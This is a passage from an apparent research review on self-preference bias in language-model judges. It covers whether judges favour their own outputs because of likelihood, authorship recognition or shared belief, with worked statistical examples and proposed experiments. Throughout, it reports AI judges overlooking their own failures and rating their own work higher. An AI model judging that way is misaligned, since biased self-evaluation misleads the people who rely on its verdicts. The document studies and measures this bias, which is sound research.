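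The IFEval ratio is hard to interpret because some judges miss nearly every failure. Across the whole dataset, Gemma-4B missed 98.6% of its own failures and 95.8% of those by unrelated models. Its ratio could not have exceeded 1.04 even if it had accepted all of its own bad outputs. So a ratio near 1 can mean that a judge misses nearly all failures, regardless of which model produced them.

The LiveCodeBench interval is probably too narrow. The bootstrap resampled test verdicts as though they were independent, but the 5,685 tests come from only 177 problems, about 32 tests per problem. A single bug can cause one program to fail many tests, and a judge that misses the bug may get all of them wrong. With m verdicts per problem and a correlation of ρ between them, the variance of an average grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ. If m is 32 and ρ is 0.3, the factor is 10.3 and the interval should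 be about three times as wide. The current lower limit of 1.10 leaves little room for such a correction.

Clustering affects other studies too. Awuni and colleagues had 9,312 rows from only 194 prompts, and they clustered their standard errors by prompt. Zhou and colleagues used an F-test that counts each sample separately, even though the same question appears in several language pairs. In each case, additional judges, tests or translations provide less information than the same number of new questions would.

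Results from rubric marking may not carry over to pairwise judging. When a judge marks one output at a time, there is no likelihood gap between outputs, and the judge cannot compare its own text with another model's. On IFEval, the researchers found much stronger self-preference when judges compared two outputs, so a perplexity analysis of those pairwise choices might have found a larger authorship effect than 0.94 suggests.

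### Self-recognition and reasoning

The same researchers asked each of the nine judges whether it had written each output, then divided its own outputs according to the reply. These are the self-preference ratios:

| Dataset | Recognised as its own | Not recognised |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 1.16 (1.06 to 1.29) | 1.09 (0.99 to 1.21) |
| HealthBench | 1.01 (0.99 to 1.03) | 0.78 (0.67 to 0.94) |
| LiveCodeBench | 1.88 (1.75 to 2.02) | 0.72 (0.67 to 0.78) |

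On LiveCodeBench, judges were lenient towards their own programs when they recognised them and stricter than average when they did not. Lower perplexity among the recognised programs could explain this. Differences between judges could also contribute, because the ratios pool nine judges. If one judge labels nearly every output as its own and another labels almost none, the first mostly adds to the recognised group and the second to the unrecognised group. Splitting each judge's outputs by recognition within narrow ranges of perplexity would better separate these explanations.

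A judge can reach different verdicts on the same text depending on how much it reasons. On IFEval, Claude Sonnet's ratio was 0.98 at its default setting and 1.63 with high reasoning effort, while its accuracy rose from 84% to 92%. GPT-5's ratios at low, medium and high effort were 1.71, 1.48 and 1.60. The researchers conclude that reasoning does not reduce self-preference and may increase it, but the intervals around these ratios are all wide, and Claude's two overlap.

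The ratio can also rise while the judge makes fewer mistakes. Suppose a judge overlooks 36% of failures in its own outputs and 36% in others', and reasoning reduces these rates to 24% and 15%, respectively. The ratio rises from 1.0 to 1.6, even though the judge now accepts fewer of its own bad outputs. For ranking models, the difference between the two rates also matters, and here it grows from 0 to 9 percentage points.

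### Errors in the likelihood measure

The earlier examples assumed that the likelihood gap was known. In practice, a researcher may measure it incorrectly by scoring only part of an answer, using the wrong chat template or relying on another model's probabilities. These errors can make authorship appear to affect the judge's choice when only likelihood does.

Take the judge from the 200-pair example, which picks the more probable answer 80% of the time, whoever wrote it. Its own answer is the more probable one in 160 of 200 own pairs. Now add 200 comparison pairs in which answer 1 is the more probable in exactly half. Suppose the measurement gets the sign of the gap wrong in 25% of pairs, at random in both sets. The researcher selects the pairs in which the measured gap favours the judge's own answer, or answer 1 in the comparison pairs:

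| | Own pairs | Comparison pairs |
|---|---|---|
| True gap also favours it | 160 × 0.75 = 120 | 100 × 0.75 = 75 |
| True gap favours the opponent | 40 × 0.25 = 10 | 100 × 0.25 = 25 |
| Pairs selected | 130 | 100 |
| Wins | 120 × 0.8 + 10 × 0.2 = 98 | 75 × 0.8 + 25 × 0.2 = 65 |
| Win rate | 75.4% | 65.0% |

The judge appears to favour its own answers by 10.4 points at equal measured likelihood, although authorship has no effect. This happens because the measurement is more reliable when it agrees with what is usually true. It is correct in 120 of 130 cases (92%) when it gives the judge's own answer the higher likelihood, but in only 75% of cases when it gives the higher likelihood to answer 1 in a comparison pair.

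The false effect is larger among the remaining 70 pairs, where the measured gap favours the other model. The judge's own answer wins 38 of these (54.3%), while answer 1 wins 35% of the corresponding comparison pairs. Averaged over all 200 own pairs, the false effect is 13.5 points. The unadjusted difference is 18 points (68% against 50%), so this noisy control removes only a quarter of a difference that an accurate control would remove completely.

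Statisticians have studied this problem in general. *A Class of Semiparametric Tests of Treatment Effect* (2016) discusses earlier results in which misclassifying a confounder leaves an estimate biased towards its unadjusted value, and notes that tests using a noisy confounder will often produce false positives. Zhang and Lee (2024), in *A general condition for bias attenuation by a nondifferentially mismeasured confounder*, show that adjusting for the noisy variable still reduces bias in many realistic cases. A noisy likelihood control is therefore usually better than none, but any authorship effect that remains may come from the noise.

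Collecting more data does not help. In the example, the 10.4-point difference is about 1.7 standard errors, so it is not significant at the 5% level. With ten times as many pairs, the same difference would be 5.4 standard errors, and the authorship effect would appear highly significant. In *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, Westfall and Yarkoni (2016) found that false positives were most common with large samples and moderately reliable measures, with rates approaching 100% in some cases.

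A simple formula shows how much noise would be enough to explain a published result. Suppose choices follow a linear model in which only likelihood matters, with slope b, and own answers have an average gap d higher than comparison answers. Let λ be the reliability of the measured gap, meaning the share of its variation within each group that reflects true differences. The regression then gives authorship a false coefficient of

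b × d × (1 − λ)

Awuni and colleagues' family coefficient fell from 0.299 to 0.116 when they added the likelihood gap. If likelihood explained the whole family effect, b × d would be about 0.299, and measuring the gap with a reliability of 0.61 would leave a coefficient of 0.116. This calculation is rough because their model was logistic. But they scored only the first 400 characters of each answer, so the reliability could be about that low, and measurement error could account for the whole remaining family effect.

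The formula assumes that errors are unrelated to authorship. This assumption fails if a substitute scorer underestimates the probability of phrases in the judge's own text to which the judge assigns high probability. The measured gap would then be too small mainly in own pairs, and the false authorship effect would be larger.

Scoring the full answer with the judge itself is the most direct way to reduce these errors. Researchers can also measure each gap more than once, perhaps under several neutral system prompts, and estimate reliability from how well the measurements agree. Structural equation models, which Westfall and Yarkoni recommend, can include this estimate in the regression. Repeated measurements help only with errors that vary from one measurement to the next. If every measurement stops after 400 characters, the measurements may agree closely but all miss the rest of the answer.

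### Coefficients near zero

A non-significant authorship coefficient doesn't show that authorship has no effect. If b_S is 0.10 with a standard error of 0.10, its 95% interval runs from about −0.10 to 0.30, or odds ratios from 0.91 to 1.34. These data are consistent with both no effect and a fairly strong one. The upper limit, a 34% increase in odds, is almost the same as the 35% increase that Awuni and colleagues found for family before they adjusted for likelihood.

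Small samples are one cause of such wide intervals. On IFEval, GPT-5 failed only 32 criteria and overlooked 7 of those failures. Its self-preference ratio was 1.47, with an interval from 0.48 to 2.53, so the data fit both strong self-preference and its opposite.

A strong association between authorship and the likelihood gap has a similar effect. If their correlation is 0.9, the standard error of b_S is about 2.3 times what it would be if they were unrelated, since 1/√(1 − 0.9²) = 2.29. Poor overlap can then make the coefficient too imprecise to interpret. To support a claim that authorship makes no practical difference, a researcher has to decide in advance how large an effect would matter, then show that the whole interval lies below that size.

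Even a precise estimate near zero can hide self-preference if it pools several judges. In a regression on 211,872 HealthBench verdicts, *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* found no clear overall effect of authorship because judges with opposite biases cancelled out in the pooled coefficient. GPT-5 was 1.54 times as likely to overlook its own failures as those of unrelated models, while Llama 4 Maverick was 0.71 times as likely.

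## Controls that rewrite answers or change labels

Binning, matching and regression use answer pairs as they are, so an unmeasured difference between the answers can distort the result. A researcher can instead edit one answer and have the judge compare the pair again. The question, the judge and the other answer stay the same, so if the verdict changes more than random variation would explain, the edit caused the change.

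An edit usually changes several things at once. Suppose a researcher rewrites "The war ended in 1648" as "It was in 1648 that the war came to its end" to make it less probable under the judge model without changing its meaning. The new sentence is also longer and clumsier, and it may look less like the judge's own output. If the judge then chooses it less often, the cause could be likelihood, quality or apparent authorship.

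### Replacing two words

In *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, Mahbub and Feng (2026) used small edits to make it harder for judges to recognise their own answers. They were following up a 2024 hypothesis by Panickssery, Bowman and Feng that self-preference comes partly from self-recognition.

Their questions came from QuALITY, a multiple-choice test on English passages of about 4,200 words. Each model chose an option and gave a reason. Five judges, ranging from Llama-3.1-8B to DeepSeek-V3, then compared their own answers with other models' answers in both orders. The researchers dropped verdicts that changed with the order and focused on harmful cases, in which the judge's own answer was wrong and the competitor's was right. In these cases, self-recognition and self-preference correlated at 0.63.

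Llama-3.3-70B, which was not one of the judges, then replaced two words in each judge's answer with synonyms. Self-recognition fell, and the judges voted for the competitor's right answer more often. The same happened with four additional judges (figures in percent; accuracy is for harmful cases only, self-recognition for all cases):

| Judge | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Self-recognition before | Self-recognition after |
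|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Small-24B | 26.8 | 33.5 | 8.3 | 7.1 |
| Kimi-K2 | 28.8 | 32.2 | 67.0 | 65.9 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 28.3 | 31.4 | 76.2 | 72.9 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 60.6 | 63.9 | 46.2 | 42.8 |

Mistral-Small gained the most accuracy, 6.7 points, even though it had rarely recognised its own answers before the edits. The edits may therefore affect votes by some means other than recognition.

Mahbub and Feng tested whether the edits had made the answers worse by having 30 annotators compare 500 original answers with their edited versions, with five judgements per pair. They found no significant difference in quality. They also showed the same edited answers to judges that had not written them. All the judges reacted more strongly to edits in their own answers, and Mahbub and Feng conclude that the edits work mainly by reducing self-recognition.

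The familiarity account predicts the same results. Mahbub and Feng did not measure perplexity, but their reason for expecting small edits to work comes from research on detecting machine-written text. Detectors use the fact that a small edit changes a text's perplexity more under the model that wrote it than under other models. Suppose an answer has 50 tokens and the edit replaces two of them with tokens that each have a log-probability of −5.3. If the judge wrote the answer and gave the original tokens −0.3 each, the mean log-probability falls by 0.2. If another model wrote it and the judge gave those tokens −2.3 each, the mean falls by only 0.12. A judge that chose answers only by likelihood would therefore also react more strongly to edits in its own text.

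The edits can also cause right answers to lose votes. When Mahbub and Feng included pairs in which the judge's own answer was right, overall accuracy rose for six of nine judges, but DeepSeek-V3's fell by 2.8%.

A second experiment used programs, since running them can show whether an edit changed what they do. Qwen3-Coder-480B restyled programs written by two Llama judges, and the researchers discarded the 2% of rewrites that gave different output on the test cases. Against six competing models, the two judges' accuracy in harmful cases rose in eight of twelve comparisons and fell in none. In one comparison, Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy rose from 67% to 83% while its self-recognition stayed at 0%. The samples were small (4 and 5 out of 6 would give those percentages), but the result again suggests that votes can change without a change in recognition.

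### Paraphrase by the judge

Mahbub and Feng then tried a more thorough edit, having the judge paraphrase the competitor's answer so that both answers would be in the judge's style. Harmful self-preference and self-recognition both increased, although they had expected the edit to reduce self-preference further.

This result is strong evidence against the familiarity account only if the judge assigns its paraphrases a higher probability than the competitor's original wording, which should help the competitor under that account. A judge's own paraphrase should be more probable to it, but without perplexity measurements nobody knows whether these were. The judge wrote them with the competitor's answer in its prompt, and text that is probable given that prompt may be improbable given the question alone. Each paraphrase also had to keep a claim that the judge had rejected in its own answer, and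 the words that express this claim may still be improbable.

Suppose a 40-token answer has 35 tokens of ordinary wording with a log-probability of −1.5 each and 5 tokens of disputed content at −6 each, for a mean of −2.06. A paraphrase that raises only the ordinary wording, to −0.5 per token, brings the mean to −1.19. If the judge's own answer has a mean of −0.5, the likelihood gap shrinks from 1.56 to 0.69. The judge still assigns its own answer a higher mean log-probability, but under the familiarity account its self-preference should weaken. If the real paraphrases had this effect, likelihood alone cannot explain the increase in self-preference.

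Lower quality might explain the paraphrase result. The human check covered synonym replacement, but Mahbub and Feng report no such check for the paraphrases, which could have lost details that made the competitor's reasoning convincing. In both experiments, they edited only one of the two answers, the judge's in the synonym experiment and the competitor's in the paraphrase experiment, and the edited answer lost votes. The same pattern would appear if editing an answer generally made judges less likely to choose it. The comparison with third-party judges makes that unlikely for the synonyms, but the paraphrases need the same comparison.

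Mahbub and Feng's explanation is shared belief. Once both answers have the same style, the judge picks the one it agrees with, which in harmful cases is its own wrong answer. This explains why self-preference survives the paraphrase, but not by itself why it increases, because the judge held the same belief before the paraphrase. Perhaps the disagreement had less effect on the judge's choice when the styles differed, or the original wording had made the competitor's case better.

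To compare the influence of style and belief, the researchers paired the judge's chosen option with a reason written by the competitor, and the competitor's option with a reason written by the judge. The three stronger judges became more likely to choose the competitor's correct option when it came with reasoning they had written. The two weaker judges became more likely to choose their original wrong option when it came with the competitor's reasoning. The stronger judges' result is consistent with both recognition and familiarity, but strong models may also write better arguments. Researchers could test this by checking whether a competent third-party judge also finds the correct option more convincing with the new reason.

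### One style for both answers

Rewriting both answers avoids the problem of editing only one. In *Beyond the Surface*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite both answers in an "attractive" or humorous style. They measured bias with the DBG score, which is how often the judge picks its own answers minus how often those answers win under a gold judgement. The gold judgement combines the votes of strong outside models, normally GPT-4o-mini, Gemini-1.5-Flash and DeepSeek-V3, but the researchers left out DeepSeek-V3 for the rewriting experiment. On 100 pairs of original answers, the gold judgement agreed with human annotators 74% of the time.

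By this measure, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct showed no self-preference on its original answers against Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. It gave its own answers a win rate of 52.3%, more than Llama's 50.0% but less than the gold judgement's 54.5%.

Rewriting reduced the scores without eliminating them:

| Judge | Style | DBG score before (%) | DBG score after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | Attractive | 3.3 | 1.4 |
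| Llama-3.1-8B | Attractive | 18.7 | 7.2 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | Humorous | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Humorous | 8.4 | 5.9 |

Chen and colleagues infer that style contributes to self-preference and that content may account for the rest. Familiarity could explain the drop in self-preference equally well, since neither answer is now in the judge's own words and the likelihood gap has probably shrunk. The paper reports no perplexities to confirm that the gap shrank.

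The reduction could also come from a change in answer quality. Suppose a weak judge picks at random, so its own answers win 50% of the time, but they win only 31% of the time under the gold judgement. The DBG score is the difference, 19 points. If DeepSeek-V3 improves the answers while rewriting them, their win rate under the gold judgement might rise to 43%. The score would then fall to 7 points, although the judge still picks at random. The same dependence on answer quality may inflate the score of 41.7% for Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, whose answers were compared with those of a much larger Llama model.

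Chen and colleagues checked whether the rewrites kept the original meaning by converting both sets of answers into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's content, and plotting them in two dimensions. The two sets overlapped heavily. Such a plot can show that the answers are still about the same topics, but adding or removing the word "not" may hardly change an answer's position. Human readers would have to compare each original with its rewrite to confirm that the meaning stayed the same.

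In another experiment, the researchers trained both models on the same conversations to make them more alike. Llama-3.1-8B's score fell from 10.5% to 2.1% and Qwen2.5-7B's from 2.1% to 1.1%. The shared training should bring the two models' likelihoods closer, but it also brings their opinions closer, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of familiarity from that of shared belief.

### Pairs of equal quality

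Researchers can avoid damaging answers by selecting pairs that are already equally good instead of rewriting the text. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* uses this method. Two outside models, GPT-5-Chat-Latest and Gemini-2.5-Pro, scored answers to 100 questions on a scale of 0 to 10. Two answers counted as equally good if the averages of their two scores differed by at most 0.25. The 20 judges split almost evenly between favouring and disfavouring their own answers.

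This tolerance is narrow compared with the noise in the scores. The two outside models' scores for the same answer differed by more than 0.25 about half the time. Humans agreed with the method's "equal" or "unequal" labels on 79.8% of deliberately difficult pairs. Noise can also favour strong models, because when a strong and a weak model's answers receive the same noisy score, the strong model's answer is on average slightly better. A strong model that picks its own answer when judging may therefore be right.

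The bias score is the share of equal pairs in which the judge picks its own answer in both orders, minus a baseline from pairs written by two other models. LongCat-Flash-Chat picked its own answer in both orders 74.1% of the time and had a baseline of 43.4%, so its score was 0.307.

The baseline doesn't remove general preferences for style and length, although the paper presents it as a way to do so. It counts each pair of outside answers twice, once with each answer as the target, and measures how often the judge picks the target in both orders. If the judge chooses consistently, exactly one of the two targets wins, whichever answer it prefers. The baseline is therefore half the share of pairs on which the judge is consistent. LongCat's 43.4% implies that it is consistent on about 87% of outside pairs, but doesn't show which kinds of answers it prefers. A judge that prefers long answers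 and tends to write them gets a positive score whether or not authorship affects its choices.

Likelihood is also uncontrolled. Most judges probably assign higher likelihood to their own answers even in pairs of equal quality, so the familiarity account could explain the positive scores. The negative scores are harder to explain this way. Claude Sonnet 4.5 picked its own answer in both orders only 19.3% of the time, against a baseline of 42.2%. Researchers could investigate this with the open-weight Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which scored −0.151. If it assigns higher likelihood to its own answers in these pairs, something else must be outweighing familiarity.

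### Authorship labels and selections without prose

Changing only the stated author leaves the answer's text unchanged, so the response likelihood given only the question is identical under every label. None of the rewriting methods can guarantee this.

*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* combines this with a task that contains no prose by the models. Ten models each chose 20 items from the same list of 200 one-sentence story constraints, such as events and characters, and repeated this 30 times. The selections could not reveal a model's phrasing, but they still differed by model. A simple classifier identified the model behind a selection 50.7% of the time, about five times the chance rate.

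The models then rated all 300 selections on four seven-point scales, with the source of each selection hidden. Judges rated their own selections 0.18 points higher on average, after adjustment for quality and each judge's severity. That difference came from Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3, which used two adjacent scores for at least 81% of their ratings on each scale. Without these two judges, the difference fell to 0.003 points.

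A second analysis kept all ten judges and allowed self-preference to vary between them. It found no significant average effect, but self-preference varied widely, with a standard deviation between judges of 0.41 to 0.63 points. Some judges may therefore favour their own selections while others mark them down.

The paper counts the lack of an average effect as evidence against familiarity but does not measure likelihood. Likelihood is fairly easy to estimate in the selection task, even for closed models. If a model chose a constraint in 24 of its 30 runs, its probability of choosing that constraint is roughly 0.8. A researcher could average the logarithms of these probabilities over a selection, with a small correction for constraints the model never chose, and test whether the judge rates its more probable selections higher.

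For the label experiment, the researchers paired each judge's own selections with selections by another model that the judge had rated almost equally. They showed each selection once as "your own selection" and once as from "another language model". The first label raised scores by 0.43 points relative to the second, and all ten judges gave higher scores under it. The actual source of the selection had no significant effect. Compared with their ratings without labels, six judges gave higher scores under the self-label and lower scores under the other-model label. GPT-5.5 lowered its scores by 0.34 points under the other-model label but did not raise them under the self-label.

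A follow-up used research proposals that Claude Haiku 4.5 had rewritten in a uniform style. The self-label raised overall scores by 0.20 points on a ten-point scale and novelty by 0.24, but lowered feasibility by 0.12. A judge that simply favored its own work would not rate it less feasible, so the label may instead bring in expectations about language models' proposals.

In both experiments the judges rated one item at a time, and a forced choice between two labelled answers could produce a different effect.

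### Self-recognition as a rival explanation

Without a label, a judge can favour an answer because of its authorship only if it recognises the text. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024), Panickssery, Bowman and Feng made self-recognition the main alternative to familiarity as an explanation for self-preference. They found that GPT-4 could tell its own text from human text and, in work that included fine-tuning models, that self-recognition correlated linearly with the strength of self-preference.

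Later studies reached different conclusions about whether models recognise their own text. St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Generated Text Recognition*, attribute much of the disagreement to the form of the test. They tested 21 models on summaries, conversations, safety questions and code, with either one text or two, and accuracy was generally higher with two.

They also found strong evidence for a quality heuristic, in which models tend to claim authorship of whichever text they think is better. When asked to pick their own text from a pair, models were more accurate the higher they ranked above the other model in a ranking based on human votes. Against stronger models, their accuracy fell below chance. The researchers also asked models which text was better instead of which one they had written. Across models, the rates at which they picked their own text on the two questions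 were closely related, with R² between 0.61 and 0.89 depending on the type of text.

A correlation between recognition and preference, such as the 0.63 in Mahbub and Feng's harmful cases, can therefore arise because a model's answers to both questions reflect the same opinion about quality. But judging by quality doesn't explain all recognition. When St. Amand and colleagues estimated recognition accuracy against equally ranked models in the standard two-text format, 21 of 23 model configurations scored above 50%, and for 17 of them the entire 95% interval was above 50%.

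To test whether recognizing its own text makes a model prefer it, the researchers trained three models to identify their own text and then used them as judges on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of 805 instructions. After training on pairs of conversational answers, GPT-OSS 20B ranked its own answers 0.76 places higher on average and Qwen 3.0 30B ranked its own 0.45 places higher. Llama 3.1 8B ranked its own lower in five of seven training conditions.

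They then trained two of the models to claim another model's text as their own, and each began ranking that other model's answers higher. GPT-OSS 20B ranked Qwen's answers 1.14 places higher after learning to claim Qwen's text. Qwen, trained to claim text by GPT-OSS 120B, ranked that model's answers 0.33 places higher.

Familiarity alone does not easily explain this, because the training rewarded identifying the text correctly, not writing it. The training could still have changed the likelihoods, so researchers would need to score Qwen's answers under GPT-OSS before and after it. A simpler explanation than recognition is that a model that has learned to pick Qwen's text whenever it compares two answers may keep doing so when the question changes from "which is yours?" to "which is better?", without any belief about authorship affecting its view of quality.

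### How recognition may depend on likelihood

A judge usually has no record of having written an answer. It could still recognise the text from how close each token is to what it would have written, which is what response likelihood measures. Familiarity and recognition would then be two stages of one process, in which authorship raises likelihood, likelihood leads to recognition, and recognition leads to preference. A regression that controls for likelihood would also remove the effect of recognition, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that recognition has no effect on preference.

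G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, provide some evidence for the link between likelihood and recognition. They measured entropy, which describes how uncertain a model is about the next token:

H = −Σ_v p_v log p_v

Here p_v is the probability of token v, and the sum runs over the vocabulary. If two tokens each have a probability of 0.5, H is 0.69. If one has a probability of 0.99 and the other 0.01, H is 0.06. Unlike perplexity, entropy does not depend on which token comes next.

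G. and Lindsey had five chat models read answers to the same 20 prompts, and each model was least uncertain when reading its own answers. For Llama-3.1-70B this was true even when the answer appeared in the user's message, where judges normally see answers, though the difference was smaller. The version of Llama without chat training showed no such difference. The effect was essentially absent in models with about 2 billion parameters and largest in those with about 70 billion.

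Part of the effect comes from surprise, the negative log-probability of the token the model has just read. When the researchers added a surprising token to a text, the model's uncertainty about the next token tended to rise. They also found internal representations that track surprise, and shifting the model's activity towards higher surprise increased its uncertainty. The model therefore has a likelihood-based signal that differs between its own text and other text.

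It is less clear whether judges use this signal to identify their own answers. G. and Lindsey also asked Llama-3.1-70B whether someone else had written the beginning of its reply. They could reverse its verdict by replacing its stored representation of the user's request with that of a different request. The part of this change along the surprise and entropy representations had no effect on the verdict, and the rest had the full effect. The model seems to have compared the reply with the one it had planned. G. and Lindsey also cite earlier work by Ackerman and Panickssery in which perplexity poorly predicted Llama-3-8B-Instruct's authorship judgements.

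A judge reading two finished answers in a new conversation has no stored intention to write either one, so it may have to rely more on the text, including its likelihood. To test this, researchers could ask a judge to identify its own answer in pairs where the other model's answer is equally likely. If accuracy then falls to chance, recognition probably depends on likelihood or something closely tied to it.

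### Varying likelihood and quality independently

None of these studies measured likelihood before and after rewriting, but an open-weight judge makes this straightforward. An experiment could proceed as follows:

1. Collect pairs on questions with checkable answers, each with one answer by the judge and one by another model. Exactly one answer is right, and the judge wrote the right one in half of the pairs. Record which answer the judge gives when asked the question again, as a measure of its belief.
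2. Have a third model write several paraphrases of both answers, so that neither goes into the comparison unedited.
3. Score every paraphrase under the judge after the question alone, with the correct chat template. Keep one version of the pair in which the right answer is more probable and one in which the wrong answer is, with gaps of similar size.
4. Have people who don't know the sources or scores check that each paraphrase makes the same claims as the original and is equally clear. Discard any that fail.
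5. Ask the judge to compare the answers in both orders.

Step 3 is necessary because an instruction to write in the judge's style doesn't guarantee a higher likelihood. Step 4 keeps the less probable version from also being worse.

Suppose the log-odds that the judge picks the right answer are the sum of three effects: q for being right, l for being more probable and a for being the judge's own. The last two change sign when they favour the wrong answer. With q = 1.5, l = 0.7 and a = 0.3, the judge picks the right answer this often:

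| | Judge wrote the right answer | Other model wrote the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer more probable | 92% | 87% |
| Wrong answer more probable | 75% | 62% |

Ordinary evaluation data mostly fill the 92% and 62% cells, because the judge's own answer is usually the more probable one. The difference between these cells depends on l + a, so it cannot separate the effect of familiarity from that of authorship. Rewriting answers fills the other two cells. Half the difference in log-odds between the rows then gives l, and half the difference between the columns gives a. Under the strongest version of the familiarity account, a is zero. If a is positive, the recorded beliefs can help show whether shared belief is responsible, since a judge is likely to agree with its own answer.

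A more probable wording may also have a style that most readers would prefer, even if the human checkers find the two versions equally clear. To separate style from likelihood, the researchers could add a second open-weight judge and select pairs of paraphrases that the two judges rank in opposite orders by likelihood. A shared preference for polished writing would make both judges favor the same version. If each judge instead favors the version to which it assigns the higher probability, the effect depends on the judge's own likelihoods.

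## When choices and likelihood come apart

When experiments vary likelihood and quality separately, a judge's forced choices may not follow response likelihood, or may persist when the responses are equally likely. This pattern could reflect a preference distinct from what the judge finds probable, but it could also arise because the judge nearly always answers "A" or because the likelihood measure is inaccurate.

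### Three kinds of dissociation

A choice is steady if the model picks the same answer in both orders of presentation, under different labels (such as 1 and 2 instead of A and B), and after small changes to the prompt's wording. If a choice is not steady, the model may have made it out of a tendency to favor a particular position or label.

In one kind of dissociation, a judge consistently favors one of two equally probable answers. Likelihood cannot explain that preference, but it may still affect the judge's other choices. Suppose the log-odds of picking answer 1 are 0.7 times the likelihood gap, plus 1.5 because its explanation is clearer. The judge's probability of picking answer 1 is then 82% when the gap is zero and 90% when the gap is 1.

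When two answers of different lengths have the same mean log-probability per token, the shorter one has the higher total. A judge that consistently picks the shorter answer may therefore be choosing by total log-probability. A consistent preference for the longer answer may instead reflect its length.

In another kind of case, the judge consistently picks the less probable answer. This shows that the judge doesn't always pick the more probable answer, though likelihood may still influence its choice and be outweighed by something else. In the example, a gap of −1 leaves log-odds of 0.8, so answer 1 still wins 69% of the time. Small measurement errors cannot explain a choice of the less probable answer if the gap is large.

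A large gap in likelihood can, however, come from very few tokens. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) made models begin their solutions to maths problems with different first tokens. The instruction-tuned version of Gemma 4 31B gave its most probable first token a probability of 0.995 and its twentieth choice about 3 in 10 million, but its accuracy was nearly the same with either. The base version spread its probability more evenly, and its accuracy fell from 70% with the top token to 55% with the twentieth. In the tuned model, starting with the twentieth choice instead of the top one lowers a solution's total log-probability by about 15, which would lower the mean by 0.75 in a 20-token answer. A judge that picks such an answer is choosing the less probable text, but the whole gap may come from one token that hardly affects quality.

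A judge's choices may also show no relation to likelihood across many pairs. If the likelihood gaps between paired responses vary widely and the measure is accurate, this result rules out a large average effect of likelihood. If the gaps vary little, it rules out very little. Suppose a judge's preference, in log-odds, is half the likelihood gap plus unrelated variation with a standard deviation of 1. If the gaps have a standard deviation of 2, gap and preference correlate at 0.71. If the gaps have a standard deviation of 0.2, the correlation is 0.10, although each unit of likelihood has the same effect in both cases.

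Rodriguez and colleagues reported in 2025 that the correlation between Gemma-2-2B's answer probabilities and its yes/no endorsements was 0.76 for words and their categories, but only 0.19 for trivia questions and 0.06 for the last words of passages. A restricted range probably contributed to some of the low correlations, because the trivia and passage datasets contain only right answers. In the passages, the right word was among the model's 100 most probable continuations 99% of the time. Prompt wording also mattered, since three other wordings of the category task gave correlations of 0.78, 0.68 and 0.54.

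A bias toward one label can also hide a relation between a judge's choices and response likelihood. If the judge assigns nearly all the probability to "A" in both orders, every answer has a choice score near 0.5, so there is almost no variation for likelihood to predict.

Even when likelihood is measured well and each pair is judged in both orders, a judge's choices may differ from the likelihoods for several reasons. The judge may follow another surface cue, such as headings or length. It may do what the prompt asks, for instance by rewarding accuracy when the more probable answer is wrong. Or a model may use different information to evaluate a text than to generate one, in which case no preference would be needed to explain the difference. Studies of grammar have tested this last possibility most directly.

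### Prompted judgements and direct probabilities

Linguists can test whether a model has learned a rule of grammar in two ways. They can compare the likelihoods it assigns to two nearly identical sentences, such as "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied", usually without asking it a question first. Or they can give it a forced choice by showing it both sentences and asking which is better.

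Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, compared prompting with direct probability measurement on six models, from an 80-million-parameter Flan-T5 to OpenAI's text-davinci-003. The tasks were to predict the last word of a sentence, choose the more plausible of two last words ("The archer released the arrow" or "interview"), judge one sentence, and choose between two sentences. Comparing probabilities directly nearly always gave the best results. The methods agreed less as the task and the prompt became less like plain next-word prediction.

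Those models are old and mostly small, and part of the result does not hold for larger models. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, tested 21 open models with 1.5 to 405 billion parameters on 1,048 sentence pairs, using eight prompts. Direct probabilities were more accurate than prompting for models with fewer than 70 billion parameters, but less accurate for the larger ones.

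Both methods were accurate in the study, but they agreed only weakly, with a Cohen's kappa of about 0.25. Kappa can be low even when accuracy is high. For example, two methods that are each right on 90% of pairs would agree on 82% of them if their errors were unrelated, and on 86.5% if kappa were 0.25. The two methods therefore tend to fail on different pairs.

Song and colleagues also correlated the strength of the two preferences on 294 pairs where at least 5% of the models disagreed. The correlation within a model never exceeded 0.25. Leaving out the easy pairs probably lowered the correlation, because both methods clearly favour the same sentence on those pairs.

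Newer models can show a large advantage for forced choice. Pasternak (2026), in *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models*, studied how emphasis fits context. After the question "Who did Phil give a book to?", the reply "Phil gave a book to the SENATOR" is natural and "Phil gave a BOOK to the senator" is odd. The test had 282 such pairs, each with eight ways of marking emphasis, such as capitals, bold and italics. The 17 models had 0.6 to 35 billion parameters.

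Direct probabilities beat chance in every model and worked better than forced choice in the small ones, but forced choice was clearly better in some larger models. Gemma 4 31B chose the right sentence 95.3% of the time with one prompt and 91.7% with another, well above its score from direct probabilities. So on some pairs it chose the right sentence even though it assigned the wrong one a higher probability.

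Pasternak suspected that chat models rarely add emphasis unprompted, which would make both sentences improbable and the difference between their likelihoods unreliable. To test this, he replaced the usual markers with random strings of symbols, which models should be even less likely to write. Accuracy fell for both methods, but by less for forced choice. Forced choice was now significantly better in twelve of the 34 combinations of model and forced-choice prompt, up from five. Response likelihood may also be a poor guide to what a model can tell apart when ordinary answers are written in an unusual style.

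### Generator-validator consistency

In other work, the model writes the text it later evaluates. *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of Language Models* (Li, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2023) calls a model consistent if its evaluation confirms what it was trying to write. The paper's opening example of inconsistency is ChatGPT, which in September 2023 answered "15" to 7 + 8 and then called "7+8=15" false.

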